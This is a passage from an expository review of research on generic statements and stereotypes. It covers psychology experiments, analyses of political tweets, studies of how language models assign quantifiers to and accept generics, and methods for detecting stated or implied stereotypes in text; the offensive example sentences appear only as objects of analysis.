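These results make it more likely that the findings about invented animals apply to stereotypes. They don't show that the generic form is responsible, because Cella and colleagues did not test quantified sentences. Kevin Reuter, Eleonore Neufeld and Guillermo Del Pinal did so in 2023 and found a similar gap for "most", "some", "typically" and "usually". They also criticised the usual way of measuring the evidence required, which averages all the percentages at which a participant accepts the sentence. With the percentages that Cella and colleagues used, someone who accepted a generic at every level from 10% to 100% would score 58%, although 10% was enough for that person. Reuter and colleagues instead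 asked participants to set the lowest percentage at which they would accept the sentence.

In a 2024 study, the same three researchers found that helpful speakers usually chose words that would give listeners roughly the right idea of prevalence, while speakers whose goals conflicted with those of their listeners chose misleading words. Someone who knew that 6% of Scots were drunkards and wanted to inform people would thus be unlikely to say "Scots are drunkards". Someone who wanted to insult Scots could say it, but could also use another vague expression.

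### A kind or an essence

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as essentialism. In 2019, Alexander Noyes and Frank Keil distinguished between thinking that a group is a kind and thinking that it has an essence. They define a kind as a group whose members are alike for some reliable reason, so that a fact about one member is probably true of others. An essence is an inner, natural cause of that likeness.

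In one study, adults learned about an invented group called Vawns. Some questions tested whether they treated Vawns as a kind, such as whether a fact about one Vawn was very likely to be true of others. Other questions tested whether they believed Vawns had an essence, such as whether a Vawn could ever become a non-Vawn. Generics made participants much more likely to treat Vawns as a kind but only slightly more likely to believe that Vawns had an essence. In further experiments, adults inferred an essence from generics about biological qualities, but not from those about social or neutral ones.

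Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, studied 240 American children aged four to nine. Generics always led the children to think that the group's qualities were not accidental. Four- and five-year-olds attributed the qualities to upbringing, while older children attributed biological qualities to an essence and cultural ones to upbringing.

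This result and the one from the experiment on painted hair could both be right, though they seem to conflict. That experiment compared generics with sentences about one individual, and generics can make an essence seem more plausible without making it the explanation children prefer. Rhodes and colleagues also reply that belief in a natural kind is one part of essentialism, alongside belief in an underlying cause such as blood or genes. They now suggest that generics may promote the first belief more consistently than the second. Neufeld and colleagues note that some researchers would classify the "kind" questions as measures of essentialism.

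Believing that Scots are a kind may be enough for the striking reading of "Scots are drunkards", because a disposition to drink need not come from an inner nature. A listener who thinks Scots learn to drink from their parents can still refuse to hire a Scot. This listener differs from one who believes in essences mainly in expecting a Scottish baby adopted by Danes to grow up like a Dane.

### What people write on Twitter

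Experiments on invented groups can't show how often people use generics to express stereotypes. Rehbein looked for evidence in 9.8 million tweets posted by accounts connected with the US Congress between June 2017 and October 2020, searching for words that refer to Americans, migrants, refugees, asylum seekers and aliens. A program trained to recognise generics and similar generalising sentences picked out 10,562 tweets. In a manual check of 100 of these, it had classified 84 correctly.

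Rehbein then grouped sentences with similar meanings to see whether politicians preferred generics for particular messages. The generics about Americans mostly expressed political demands, such as "Americans deserve better". Those about immigrants, refugees and asylum seekers were mostly positive, such as "immigrants enhance our economy", or denied an accusation, such as "immigrants are not criminals". Rehbein found no generics that stereotyped a group negatively. But of the 224 sentences with "aliens" as their subject, 155 described them as "illegal" and 30 as "criminal".

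This is evidence that a hostile description of a group need not take the form of a generic. "Criminal aliens" doesn't assert that aliens are criminals, and may refer only to those who have committed crimes, but readers who see the phrase often enough may come to associate aliens with crime. Saul has a similar worry about news reports that mention a mugger's race only when the mugger is black. Readers could learn to associate black people with crime without reading a general claim about them.

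The absence of negative generics is weaker evidence. About four fifths of the generics were about Americans, and only 92 were about aliens. Rehbein examined groups of at least ten closely similar sentences, and the tweets about aliens formed no such group. The comparison therefore left out the word that politicians hostile to immigration were most likely to use, and any insult repeated too rarely to form a group. Politicians would also have little reason to write "immigrants are not criminals" unless they thought some people believed the opposite.

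Peters and Ojea Quintana (2024), in *Are Generics and Negativity about Social Groups Common on Social Media?*, used machine learning to find generics in tweets about people. They found none in 78% of the tweets and at least one in the other 22%. Generics about ethnic groups were more common than generics about political groups. Among negative tweets, however, generics about political groups were more common, and tweets containing them were retweeted more. People may feel freer to insult a political party than an ethnic group in public, so tweets are a poor guide to what people say about ethnic groups in private.

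Tweets containing generics also received more likes and retweets. This could help stereotypes spread, but it doesn't show that the generic form attracted the attention. People may use generics more when they are angry or writing about a controversial subject, and those tweets might be popular however they were worded. Counts of tweets, likes and retweets also don't measure what readers came to believe about a group.

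### Where the two sides now stand

Saul still disagrees with Rhodes and colleagues about generics that oppose prejudice. Saul thinks that campaigners need sentences such as "Black people face discrimination", and that "boys like pink too" is good to say to a child. Rhodes and colleagues fear that such sentences make young children more essentialist. In one American study, parents who used more generics about race had children with more racial bias, although most of these generics were about structural racism. This is only a correlation, and even if generics did make young children more biased, it would not follow that adults should stop using them to describe discrimination.

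Rhodes and colleagues also argue that even if claims about "most Scots" were just as harmful, generics could still matter most, because parents use them far more often than quantifiers when talking to young children. This is a reasonable argument about how children learn, but being more common doesn't make the generic form itself more harmful. The evidence comes mainly from white, fairly well-off children in the United States, so it may not apply elsewhere.

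Neufeld and colleagues accept that generics can contribute to stereotyping, but argue that they do so less directly than many researchers have claimed and that other vague generalisations contribute too. The evidence mostly supports them. Generics seem to encourage people, especially children, to see a group as a distinct kind. But nobody has clearly shown that an adult who hears "many Scots are drunkards" thinks much better of Scots than one who hears the generic.

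## How language models interpret generics about groups

A language model learns about groups such as Scots from text in which people repeat stereotypes, joke about them and deny them, usually without giving figures. To study how a model interprets generics, researchers either ask it questions or examine the probabilities it assigns to words. These methods can give different results. For example, a model may rate "Scots are drunkards" as unacceptable and still assign "drunkards" a high probability after "Scots are".

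"Interpret" is shorthand here. A model that responds to generics in a regular way need not understand them or believe anything about Scots.

### Surprisal

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of that probability:

surprisal(token) = −log P(token | preceding text)

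A token that is certain to come next has a surprisal of 0. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half gives 0.69 and a probability of one in a thousand gives 6.9. After "tigers have", the token "stripes" should have a low surprisal and "umbrellas" a very high one.

Surprisal depends on what people write, which need not be true. A model trained on many jokes about drunken Scots would give "drunkards" a low surprisal after "Scots are", even if Scots drank little. Rare words also tend to have high surprisal, even in true sentences, so surprisal is a poor way to compare generics. In six fairly small models, Abassy and colleagues found correlations of only 0.39 to 0.46 between how predictable a generic's property was and how readily people accepted the generic. When they prompted the same models to rate the generics, the correlations with people's ratings were 0.51 to 0.84.

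### Finding the implicit quantifier

Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024), in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, reduce this problem by comparing versions of a single sentence. For "tigers have stripes", the method works as follows:

1. Write four versions of the sentence, with "all", "most", "some" or nothing in front of "tigers".
2. Give the model each version up to the verb, for example "most tigers have".
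3. Record the surprisal of the property, here "stripes". If the property has several tokens, take the average of their surprisals.
4. Choose the version in which the property has the lowest surprisal.

With invented probabilities, the results might look like this:

| Text before the property | Probability of "stripes" | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| All tigers have | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Tigers have | 0.27 | 1.31 |
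| Most tigers have | 0.24 | 1.43 |
| Some tigers have | 0.10 | 2.30 |

To find the implicit quantifier of a generic, the researchers leave out the version with no quantifier and choose among "all", "most" and "some". For stereotypes like "Scots are drunkards", "all" fits best.

The method ignores how likely the quantifier is. *Quantifying Generalizations* (Collacciani, Rambelli and Bolognesi, 2024) had compared the surprisal of whole sentences and found that models were not sensitive to quantifiers in this way. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues got a similar result when they scored whole sentences, using 2,873 sentences from web pages and Reddit comments that were either generics or contained "all", "most" or "some". With no surrounding text, whole-sentence surprisal picked the version without a quantifier for fewer than 1% of the sentences that people had written as generics. Scoring only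 the property raised this to 34%.

Guessing among the four versions would be right 25% of the time, so 34% is a modest success. Accuracy rose to 45% when the model also read the 128 tokens before the sentence, but text from unrelated documents did not help. Context improved the results much more for generics than for sentences with quantifiers, which fits Sterken's view that the meaning of a generic depends on the conversation. But context hardly changed how often each implicit quantifier fitted best.

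In three Mistral models, "all" and "most" were each the best fit for about 40% of the natural generics, and "some" was the best fit for about 18%. But Mistral-7B, the smallest of the three, matched "modern day birds descend from dinosaurs" with "some", although all birds do. It also matched "old people are savage" with "some", which seems sensible but could have been luck, given the method's mistake about birds.

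The method is more reliable on average. Abassy and colleagues repeated it with six models from different developers. In nearly every test, the properties best fitted by "all" had the highest average prevalence and those best fitted by "some" had the lowest.

### Stereotypes about real and invented groups

Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues then applied the method to 504 stereotypes. Roughly half described real groups. The researchers took the negative ones from an existing collection of offensive posts and used ChatGPT to help write the positive ones, mostly about food and traditions. For the other half, they made up ten names of peoples and combined each with twelve bad and twelve good qualities.

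| Kind of stereotype | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, real group | 144 | Liberals are corrupt |
| Positive, real group | 120 | Spaniards love gazpacho in the summer |
| Negative, invented group | 120 | Craguils are murderers |
| Positive, invented group | 120 | Corriards are warm and hospitable |

The bad qualities included being "violent drunkards", as in Leslie's original example about Scots.

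The researchers tested two versions of Mistral-7B, a base version trained only to predict text and one that had also gone through instruction tuning. Instruction tuning trains a model to follow requests, and developers often use it to reduce social bias.

Negative stereotypes fitted "all" best, while positive ones fitted "most". Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues connect this with Leslie's claim that people overgeneralise when a quality is striking. In their view, an unbiased system should match stereotypes with "some", or occasionally "most", but never with "all".

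The difference between bad and good qualities doesn't isolate the effect of danger, because the negative list includes "smell bad" and "are greedy and stingy with money", which aren't alarming in the way that murder is. The two lists also differ in grammar. Half of the bad qualities for invented groups are nouns for people, such as "murderers", "terrorists" or "alcoholics", but only one of the good ones is ("great musicians"). A model might assign a higher probability to such nouns after "all craguils are" for reasons unrelated to danger. A better test would compare "craguils are murderers" with "craguils are carpenters".

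Another possible explanation is that people often write "all" when they reject a stereotype. "Not all Muslims are terrorists" contains the words "all Muslims are terrorists". A model trained on many such denials could learn to predict "terrorists" after "all Muslims are", even if hardly anyone in its training text sincerely claimed this. This explanation works less well for craguils, since nobody has written such denials about them, though a model could have learned the general pattern from real groups.

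### "People who are" and instruction tuning

Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues tested two other wordings, as in "liberal people are corrupt" and "people who are liberal are corrupt". Earlier psychological research suggested that the form of a label affects what people infer about a group. The "people who are" wording made a large difference for negative stereotypes about real groups, and "some" now fitted best. For invented groups, "all" remained the most common fit even with this wording.

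If "people who are" favoured "some" simply because "some people who are" is a common phrase, it should have had the same effect on stereotypes about invented groups such as craguils. It did not, so the model must also be responding to what it has learned about liberals and other real groups. The longer wording may lead the model to draw on text that discusses members of these groups as individuals who differ from each other.

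But this result is about probabilities in one small model. It doesn't show that readers of "people who are Scottish are drunkards" would think better of Scots than readers of "Scots are drunkards". The longer sentence is also so awkward that few people would write it.

Instruction tuning had a similarly uneven effect. For real stereotypes, the tuned model matched fewer sentences with "all" and more with "some" than the base model did. It still often matched negative stereotypes about invented groups with "all", including when they used the "people who are" wording. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues therefore doubt that tuning reduces bias toward groups that are new to a model. Tuning may have reduced the model's use of "all" only for familiar groups, such as Muslims or liberals.

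A more charitable explanation is that the model had no other information. People who read only that lorches have purple feathers also took this to be true of nearly all lorches, and nobody would call them prejudiced. Invented peoples appear mostly in fiction, where it is not unusual for a whole race to be murderers. To tell bias from a reasonable guess, researchers could first give the model a paragraph describing many craguils, some gentle and some violent, and then measure the implicit quantifier again.

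The test also shows little about which reading the model gives a stereotype. The striking reading involves a disposition and the quasi-unique reading involves a comparison with another group, but "all", "most" and "some" express neither. If "all" fits best, the model might treat drunkenness as part of what Scots are like, or it might only have learned that "Scots" and "drunkards" often occur together. The test can't distinguish these possibilities or detect a comparison with the English.

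### Asking models about "all" and about exceptions

People often accept a sentence with "all" when the corresponding generic is true, even if they know of exceptions. Psychologists call this the generic overgeneralisation effect. In experiments by Leslie, Khemlani and Glucksberg, people accepted "all ducks lay eggs" on about half of the trials. Those who had just judged that male ducks don't lay eggs still accepted it on almost a fifth of trials.

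In *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*, Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in language models. They took 10,488 generics about animals and asked four models to list the five best quantifiers to fill the gap in sentences such as "[blank] birds can fly". They counted a list as overgeneralisation if it included "all" or "every". The rate ranged from under 10% to over 90%, depending on the model. This count is generous, because "all" is one of the first quantifiers anyone would think of when asked for five.

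Yes-or-no questions about 1,000 of the generics gave clearer evidence. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered correctly for 71% of them, for example by rejecting "all birds can fly" and accepting "penguins cannot fly". In most of the other cases, the models accepted both sentences, even though they contradict each other.

The researchers also tested what models infer about individuals, much as Khemlani and colleagues did with Jumpy the tick. For example, they told a model that sheep have horns and that a Yeb is a sheep, then asked whether it logically followed that a Yeb has horns. It doesn't, because some sheep have no horns. In some versions, they also mentioned an exception, such as sheep whose horns people had removed for safety.

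| Model | Drew the conclusion, no exception given | Drew the conclusion, exception given |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 94.4% | 16.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.5% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4 | 98.5% | 72.7% |

A single exception made GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 reject nearly all of these conclusions, although nothing suggested that the Yeb lacked horns. Allaway and colleagues point out that this may be reasonable. People usually mention only what is relevant, so someone who brings up hornless sheep may be hinting that the Yeb is one.

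Exceptions had nearly the opposite effect when models had to fill in a quantifier. When told that penguins can't fly, GPT-3.5 used "all" or "every" more often, while GPT-4 used them much less often. The instructions may have confused some models, since they were roughly "Birds can fly. However, penguins cannot fly. Therefore, [blank] birds can fly." Either way, the effect of an exception depends on the task as well as the model.

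These results are hard to apply to stereotypes because the researchers left out generics about people to avoid generating prejudiced text. GPT-3.5 might treat "Scots are drunkards" much as it treats "sheep have horns", or its training might make it reject any conclusion about a Scot's drinking.

### Whether generics contain a quantity at all

The idea of an implicit quantifier makes most sense if generics are somehow about quantities. *MGen* (2025), a paper presenting a large collection of generics from real texts, describes this view as standard in linguistics and Leslie's account as an influential alternative.

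In *Generics are not quantificational*, Cilleruelo Calderón, Almotahari and colleagues (2026) argue against the standard view. They compared the probabilities that language models assign to thousands of natural generics and quantified sentences. The models reproduced many known facts about quantifiers, but generics behaved differently from the quantified sentences that are supposed to match them. The researchers conclude that generics don't encode information about quantity. Cilleruelo Calderón and three of the others also worked on the 2024 paper, so the challenge to its premise comes largely from the people who developed the method.

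A difference in how words are used doesn't necessarily reflect a difference in what they mean. "All" and "every", for example, appear in different sentences, though both are universal. To show that generics contain no quantity, researchers have to rule out other reasons why generics and quantifiers are used differently, such as style or topic.

If the argument is right, the stereotype test still shows that Mistral-7B expects "murderers" more strongly after "all craguils are" than after "some craguils are", but it can't show that "craguils are murderers" means that all craguils are murderers. The 2024 paper already recommends similar caution because the researchers constructed the test sentences themselves. They say the results describe the quantity associated with the stereotype, not the meaning of the generic sentence.

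### What makes a model accept a generic

In October 2026, Abassy and colleagues reported direct tests of acceptance in twelve models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-4.1 and two reasoning models, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash. Each model rated how acceptable each generic was, how common the property was in the kind, and how strongly the property pointed to the kind. The generics were the 84 from the study by Ryu and colleagues, for which human ratings exist, and 732 natural generics collected by Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues.

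Like the people in that study, the models tended to give cue validity more weight when prevalence was low. Of 48 estimates of this interaction, 43 were in the same direction as people's, but only 14 of these were statistically significant. Prevalence and cue validity also explained much less of the variation in the models' ratings than in people's. For sentences that ascribe a feature to a kind, they explained 3% to 42% of the variation, depending on the model, compared with 55% for people.

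The researchers then asked the models to rate how striking each property was. Every model gave its highest average rating to the properties in striking generics, such as carrying malaria. Yet strikingness had almost no effect on whether the models accepted a generic. Leslie's account implies that it should matter more when the property is rare, but it did not. People may judge generics similarly, since danger had little effect in the experiments on island animals and aliens.

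Models were more likely to accept a generic if they rated the property as characteristic of the kind. This judgment is not easy to learn from text. Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, found that language models were sensitive to how common a property was but largely failed to distinguish properties that belong to a kind's nature from merely common ones. Models did somewhat better in the study by Abassy and colleagues, where seven of twelve rated laying eggs as more characteristic of ducks than having a radio is of cars, with similar results for other such pairs, even after the researchers controlled for prevalence.

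### Truth as the main factor

To find out what else might matter, Abassy and colleagues had the six smaller models explain their reasoning before rating the 84 sentences. The explanations often contained words such as "correct" and "known" when a model accepted a sentence, and "incorrect", "misleading" and "implies all" when it rejected one. The researchers therefore also asked all twelve models whether each statement was factually accurate and whether it claimed more than was warranted.

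Factual accuracy was the strongest predictor in almost every model. For GPT-4.1, prevalence and cue validity explained 16% of the variation in its ratings of natural generics that ascribe a feature, and adding all the other factors raised this to 49%. The models' judgements about accuracy and overstatement also accounted for most of the variation that prevalence and cue validity explained. The models rated a sentence as more accurate when most members of the group had the property, and the higher they rated its accuracy, the higher they rated its acceptability.

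This result is less informative than it may look, because "How acceptable is this sentence?" and "How factually accurate is this statement?" are similar questions and are likely to get similar answers. The models did distinguish them to some extent, rejecting up to a quarter of the statements they rated as accurate. But if a model accepts "mosquitoes carry malaria" because it rates the sentence as accurate, most of the puzzle remains, since we still need to explain that rating when so few mosquitoes carry the parasite.

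Ratings also can't show what causes a model to accept a sentence, so the researchers tried changing the models' internal processing. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. For each factor, the researchers looked for a direction in the space of hidden states where moving further along went with higher ratings on that factor. They then shifted the hidden state along that direction while the model processed a question about acceptability.

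In all six models tested, pushing towards "accurate" raised the acceptability rating of generics, on a scale from −3 to 3, by between 0.59 and 2.50 points per unit of push, depending on the model. Pushing towards "claims too much" lowered the rating, whereas a push that merely encouraged higher numbers would have raised it. Pushing towards "striking" raised the rating by 0.22 to 0.51 points, while a push in a random direction changed it by at most 0.11.

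These pushes can be larger than the normal differences between sentences, so the researchers also moved sentences with low ratings on a factor to the position of sentences with high ratings, and vice versa. Swaps for accuracy changed acceptability by up to 1.79 points, and swaps for strikingness by no more than 0.07. So information about danger can influence these models when it is exaggerated, but it has little effect at ordinary strength. The researchers did this only with small models and looked for a single direction per factor, so larger models might handle danger differently.

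### Why both results can hold

Mistral-7B matched "all" with bad qualities more than with good ones, which Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues attribute to strikingness. Abassy and colleagues found that strikingness hardly affects which sentences models accept. These results are compatible because the first concerns which quantifier best fits a sentence and the second concerns whether the sentence is acceptable. For example, a person can reject "craguils are murderers" because they think it is about all craguils.

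Something like this may happen in the models. When they rejected a generic, they often explained that it "implies all". The few sentences about people in the study by Abassy and colleagues also fit this explanation. The models agreed that most engineers are male, but they rated "engineers are male" as inaccurate and as claiming too much. On average, all twelve models rejected generics about human beings more than the rule based on prevalence and cue validity predicted. Training against stereotypes could also explain this, and so could people's own rejection of such sentences.

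The studies also used different sentences. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues tested hundreds of stereotypes, while Abassy and colleagues mostly used sentences about animals, plants and objects, and warn that their results may not apply to social groups. Danger may affect how models respond to "Muslims are terrorists" but not to "mosquitoes carry malaria". A model that has learned to reject "Scots are drunkards" when asked about it might still make a drunk character Scottish when asked to write a story.

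### Broader readings of scientific claims

If language models interpret generics more broadly than people do, they could spread exaggerated claims about a group without any hostility towards it. In *Generics in science communication*, Uwe Peters and colleagues tested whether they do, using 18 research conclusions from psychology and medicine. They collected responses from 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees, and 50 sets of responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Some conclusions were about social groups, for example "musicians and actors hold stronger growth mindsets and reject creativity myths".

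Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". For generics, ChatGPT-5 gave ratings about 0.25 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek about 0.53 points higher. Psychologists' ratings were 0.32 points lower than laypeople's, and biomedical researchers' were 0.48 points lower. Both models also rated the generics as much more credible than laypeople did.

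The generic form was probably not the main cause. Both models also rated past-tense conclusions, such as that a treatment "was" effective, higher than laypeople did, and by an even larger margin. The models seem to have taken research findings to apply widely however the researchers worded them. Rewording is therefore a less promising solution than it would be if the models overreacted to generics in particular.

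The models also differed in how they would report a finding. Asked to choose a wording for a solid result with a medium-sized effect, ChatGPT-5 chose the plain generic 52% of the time, compared with 6% of the human participants. DeepSeek, like most people, preferred "this study suggests that". A preference for generics matters more when the subject is a group of people. One conclusion was that autistic people "are at a higher risk of screen addiction compared to non-autistic individuals". If a model shortened this to "autistic people are addicted to screens", readers would see a stereotype and could not tell that the original claim was about relative risk.

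### Readings that remain untested

None of these studies tested whether a model gives a stereotype the quasi-unique reading. The questions about cue validity came closest, but they measured what models already associated with a group such as ducks, rather than what models conclude about other birds after reading a generic. Allaway and colleagues generated many examples for the stressed sentence "*birds* can fly", to which bats are an exception because they fly too, but didn't use these examples in their tests of how models reason.

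Researchers could fill this gap by telling a model that craguils and corriards live on neighbouring islands, adding "craguils are drunkards", and asking what share of each group are drunkards. If the added sentence lowered the model's estimate for corriards, the model would be drawing a comparison between the groups. If it raised only the estimate for craguils, the experiment would show no sign of a comparison.

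The striking reading needs a different test, because asking how many craguils are murderers does not show whether a model thinks craguils are disposed to violence. Researchers could describe a craguil who has never hurt anyone and ask whether that craguil is likely to become violent if provoked. They would also need to compare the answer with one about an equally peaceful corriard, and repeat the test with a harmless quality that is just as common. The stereotype test on Mistral-7B did neither. It also covered only one small model, first released in 2023, so its results may not hold for the much more capable models in use now.

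## Detecting stereotypes stated or implied as generics

Researchers use detectors, programs that flag stereotypes in text, to estimate how often a model spreads stereotypes in its own writing. Asking the model about stereotypes or checking its word probabilities does not show this, and models produce far more text than anyone could read.

Suppose a language model writes this passage for a travel blog:

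> Friends at home told us that Scots are drunkards. On our first night, a Scottish landlady helped a drunkard off her doorstep. Our next landlord came from Glasgow, so of course he was drunk by noon. Scots are drunkards, so hide your whisky.

Two of the four sentences contain the words "Scots are drunkards", but in the first the writer only reports them. The sentence about the landlady mentions a Scot and a drunkard without linking Scots to drunkenness. The sentence about the landlord doesn't mention Scots at all, but "of course" makes sense only if the writer expects people from Glasgow to be drunk. A useful detector has to tell these four sentences apart.

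Most of the research on detectors is recent. In *Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing*, Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever (2025) found 139 relevant papers among more than 6,000 from 2000 to early 2025, with a marked increase in publications from 2019. Many researchers use "stereotype", "bias" and "prejudice" interchangeably, so two detectors may detect different things. The survey lists several experiments whose best F1 scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged sentences that the detector was right to flag, with recall, the share of the sentences it should have flagged that it did flag. The experiments used different languages, target groups and kinds of text, so the scores don't show which method is best.

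### Finding the group and the quality

The simplest detector has a list of word pairs, such as "Scottish" and "drunkard", and flags any sentence that contains both words in a pair. It would flag the example about the kind landlady and miss the one about the landlord from Glasgow.

Language models are better at recognising groups that a sentence mentions indirectly. Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid (2025), in *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models*, asked five models whether sentences referred to people by race or gender. GPT-4 answered correctly about 97% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B about 95%. But the test sentences came from a collection of stereotypes about race and gender, so a program that always answered "yes" could have scored just as well. The test doesn't show how often the models would find a group in a sentence that mentions none.

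### Whether the sentence generalises

Davani, Gubbi Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *GeniL*, measured how often a sentence that mentions both a group and a quality paired with it generalises about a group. Local people had recognised some of the pairs as stereotypes. The researchers collected more than 50,000 sentences from web pages in nine languages, each containing both words of a pair, with at most 15 per pair. Three annotators judged whether each sentence generalised about a group.

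Only 5.9% of the sentences with a matching pair expressed a generalisation. One of the others used "hard drinking Russian" to describe a particular wrestler. Even for pairs that local people recognised as stereotypes, the rate was only 6.5%, compared with 4.8% for other pairs. Counting every matching pair as a stereotype would therefore overestimate the number of generalisations by a factor of about 17. Dividing the count by 17 wouldn't fix this, because the rate varied a great deal between groups and qualities.

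Davani and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise the generalising sentences. They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100, while random guessing scores about the same as the percentage of sentences that generalise, which is around 6 here. The table gives results for a classifier based on Google's PaLM 2 model and trained on all nine languages.

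| Language | Generalising sentences | Asserting a generalisation | Reporting one | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.7% | 6.0% | 1.6% | 67.3 |
| Arabic | 5.1% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 46.5 |
| Bengali | 8.7% | 5.1% | 3.6% | 17.8 |
| Spanish | 3.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 68.5 |
| French | 8.0% | 5.7% | 2.3% | 75.6 |
| Hindi | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 64.9 |
| Indonesian | 2.5% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 43.2 |
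| Malay | 7.7% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 57.9 |
| Portuguese | 5.4% | 3.8% | 1.6% | 63.0 |

The overall score was about 58, which is far better than guessing but too low for a filter that runs without human checks. In Bengali the classifier did only about twice as well as guessing. The annotators also agreed least in Arabic, Bengali and Indonesian, so either the task is harder in those languages or the labels are poorer. The Hindi score is uncertain because the researchers tested on a fifth of the sentences, which would include only about 19 Hindi generalisations.

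When few sentences generalise, even a good detector raises many false alarms. Out of 10,000 sentences with a matching pair, 590 would generalise. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags only 5% of the others would flag 531 sentences that generalise and about 470 that don't, so nearly half of its alarms would be false.

The annotation manual defines a generalisation as a broad statement suggesting that a quality applies to all members of a group. Taken literally, this definition would exclude most generics, which allow exceptions. The annotators seem to have applied it more leniently, accepting, for example, a Spanish sentence saying that Russians drink a lot of vodka.

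### Asserting a stereotype and reporting one

A detector that handles "Scots are drunkards" correctly may still treat the friends' warning as if the writer had asserted it. To separate assertions from reports, Davani and colleagues told annotators to ask whether the sentence suggests that its author believes the generalisation. If the author is only quoting someone or describing what others think, the sentence counts as a report. An example in the manual concerns a politician who said that Turks were the most diligent ethnic community in New York.

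About 79% of the generalising sentences in English asserted the generalisation, but only 45% of those in Arabic did. A detector that treated every such sentence as an assertion would misjudge writers' views much more often in Arabic than in English.

Particular words don't reliably distinguish reports from assertions. The Spanish writer who mentioned Russians and vodka added that this was "not a myth". A program that treated "myth" as a sign of denial would wrongly read the sentence as a denial. It could make the opposite mistake with the politicians in Rehbein's study who wrote that immigrants are not criminals, if it matched "immigrants" and "criminals" but missed the "not". Quotation marks are also unreliable, since people often quote a remark because they agree with it.

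Even when a detector applies the rule correctly, the result may not be what its users want. A model could write "many people say that Scots are drunkards" without further comment. This counts as a report under the rule, but readers still encounter the stereotype and are given no reason to doubt it. Davani and colleagues suggest that a filter on a model's output could arguably let reports through, while people who clean training data might need to deal with reports as well. Letting reports through makes more sense for a history of anti-Scottish jokes, where the writer has to repeat the stereotype to discuss it, than for an unexplained "many people say".

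### Stereotypes that nobody states

A classifier trained on GeniL would probably miss the landlord from Glasgow, because the dataset includes only sentences that mention both the group and the quality. Davani and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone mentions meeting a French man and adds in the next sentence, "Of course, he was rude!"

*Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Social Bias Inference Corpus to help programs recover stereotypes like these. It contains 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and extremist websites. Three crowd workers in the United States or Canada judged whether each post could offend anyone and, if so, whether it targeted a group. If it did, they named the group and wrote what the post implied about it, using simple patterns such as "women are" followed by an adjective. For example, the remark "we shouldn't lower our standards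 to hire more women" implies that women are less qualified. The corpus has about 34,000 different pairs of a group and an implication.

The workers wrote generics because the researchers asked for them. A reader of the remark about hiring might conclude only that many women are less qualified, but the patterns made that hard to express. The corpus is therefore good evidence of which qualities readers think a post links to a group, but poor evidence of how many members they think have those qualities.

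Workers agreed 76% of the time on whether a post was offensive and 80% of the time on exactly which group it targeted, but they often described the implication differently. In one post, a teacher tells a black pupil who has missed the bin with a paper ball that he is a disgrace to his race. Workers wrote, among other things, that black people are good at basketball and that black people don't take things seriously, so a program that produces only one of these implications has not necessarily failed.

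Sap and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to answer the same questions. When it labelled a post offensive, it was right 90% of the time, but it found only 70% of the offensive posts. It was weaker at deciding whether a post targeted a group, with precision and recall both around 70%. It did worst at writing the implied stereotype. For the post about the paper ball it produced "black people are trash", and for one about an election won by Hamas it produced "muslims are terrorists". For a complaint about films with all-female casts it produced nothing. It succeeded mainly when the post already contained much of the stereotype's wording.

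GPT-2 is long out of date, and current models would surely do better, but any detector should be checked for the mistake it made about Hamas. The model seems to have recognised the group and supplied a well-known stereotype about it, regardless of what the post implied. Suppose the travel writer had written, "The landlord from Glasgow counted the teabags, of course." This implies that Scots are mean with money. A detector that returned "Scots are drunkards" would be right that the sentence contains a stereotype but wrong about which one, and anyone who relied on it to write a reply would answer a claim that the travel writer hadn't made.

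Asking workers about groups only when a post seems offensive also misses many flattering stereotypes. Few workers would call "She's from Buenos Aires, so of course she can dance" offensive, but it depends on a stereotype about Argentinians just as the sentence about Glasgow depends on one about Scots.

Researchers still use the corpus. *Adaptive Prompting* (2025) uses it to test methods for detecting bias, but reduces each post to a yes-or-no label. This makes scoring easier, but a program can get the label right without identifying what the post implies. Cignarella and colleagues report that implicit stereotypes remain hard to detect because they depend heavily on context.

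### Scoring the wording

Görge and colleagues measured how strongly a sentence's wording signals a stereotype, using signs drawn from research on how people pass on stereotypes in conversation. "Scots are drunkards" has four of these signs: its subject refers to the whole group, it names the group with a noun ("Scots") instead of an adjective ("he is Scottish"), it describes a lasting trait instead of a single act, and it gives no explanation for the behaviour.

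The researchers gave each model nine worked examples and asked it eleven questions about each sentence. They compared the answers with their own labels for about 100 stereotyped sentences. On average, GPT-4 was right 83% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B 81%. Llama-3.3-70B was right 81% of the time about whether the subject was a whole group, part of one or an individual, and 76% of the time about whether the sentence described a lasting trait, a single act or something else. If its mistakes on these two questions were independent, it would get both right for about 62% of sentences.

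"Many Scots are drunkards" would be especially difficult for these models to label. The closest label is the one for part of a group, which the researchers gave to a remark about "most black kids". Llama-3.3-70B had an F1 score of 31% on this label and GPT-4 had 46%, whereas both scored between 86% and 93% on the labels for whole groups and individuals. The sample was small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large.

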